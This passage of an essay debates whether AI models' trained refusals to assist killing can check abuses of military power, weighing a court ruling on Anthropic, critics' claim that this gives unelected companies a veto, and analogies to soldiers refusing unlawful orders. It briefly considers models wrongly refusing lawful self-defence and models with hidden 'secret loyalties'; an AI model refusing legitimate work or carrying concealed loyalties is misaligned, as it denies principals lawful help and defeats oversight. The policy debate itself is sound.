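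Not every refusal would be good. A model might mistake lawful self-defence for a crime, or an enemy might learn how to trigger its refusals. Katsas was right to take that risk seriously, even if the evidence about Claude was weak. His ruling also means that a US agency may exclude a supplier because its AI might refuse a task, without showing that the supplier meant any harm. That gives companies that want military contracts a reason to train models that don't refuse.

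An AI's trained refusal to kill can therefore protect people only while the ruler cannot change its training. If we assume that AI does whatever its controller wants, such refusals offer no protection, because the controller could remove them. Before anyone has that much control, refusals could make it harder to gain, especially if several companies built them in and outsiders could check for secret loyalties. Soldiers, technicians and officials would remain a useful second barrier as long as armed forces needed them.

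### A veto for unelected companies

Anthropic's critics argue that elected leaders should decide how a country defends itself. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on.

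This objection is serious. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of votes on most shareholder matters. A company able to block a massacre could also block the defence of an ally, or demand favours in return for its cooperation. If one company had by far the best AI, letting it approve individual operations would give its head some power over armed force that no company head has today.

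It applies much less to narrow limits that a supplier publishes in advance. A government can read the limits before it signs and buy from someone else if it dislikes them, as the Pentagon did. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do that. A supplier's refusal to sell is a veto only if there is no other supplier, or if the limits are hidden inside the model.

Soldiers are not elected either, yet many democracies, including the United States, expect them to disobey clearly unlawful orders. Elected legislators could write a similar rule for military AI. It would have more legitimacy than a company's rule, but they would have to pass it while they could still enforce it. The objection also assumes that the government giving the orders is elected and obeys the law. The Soviet plotters had no such mandate, and they too told soldiers that they were acting to save the country.
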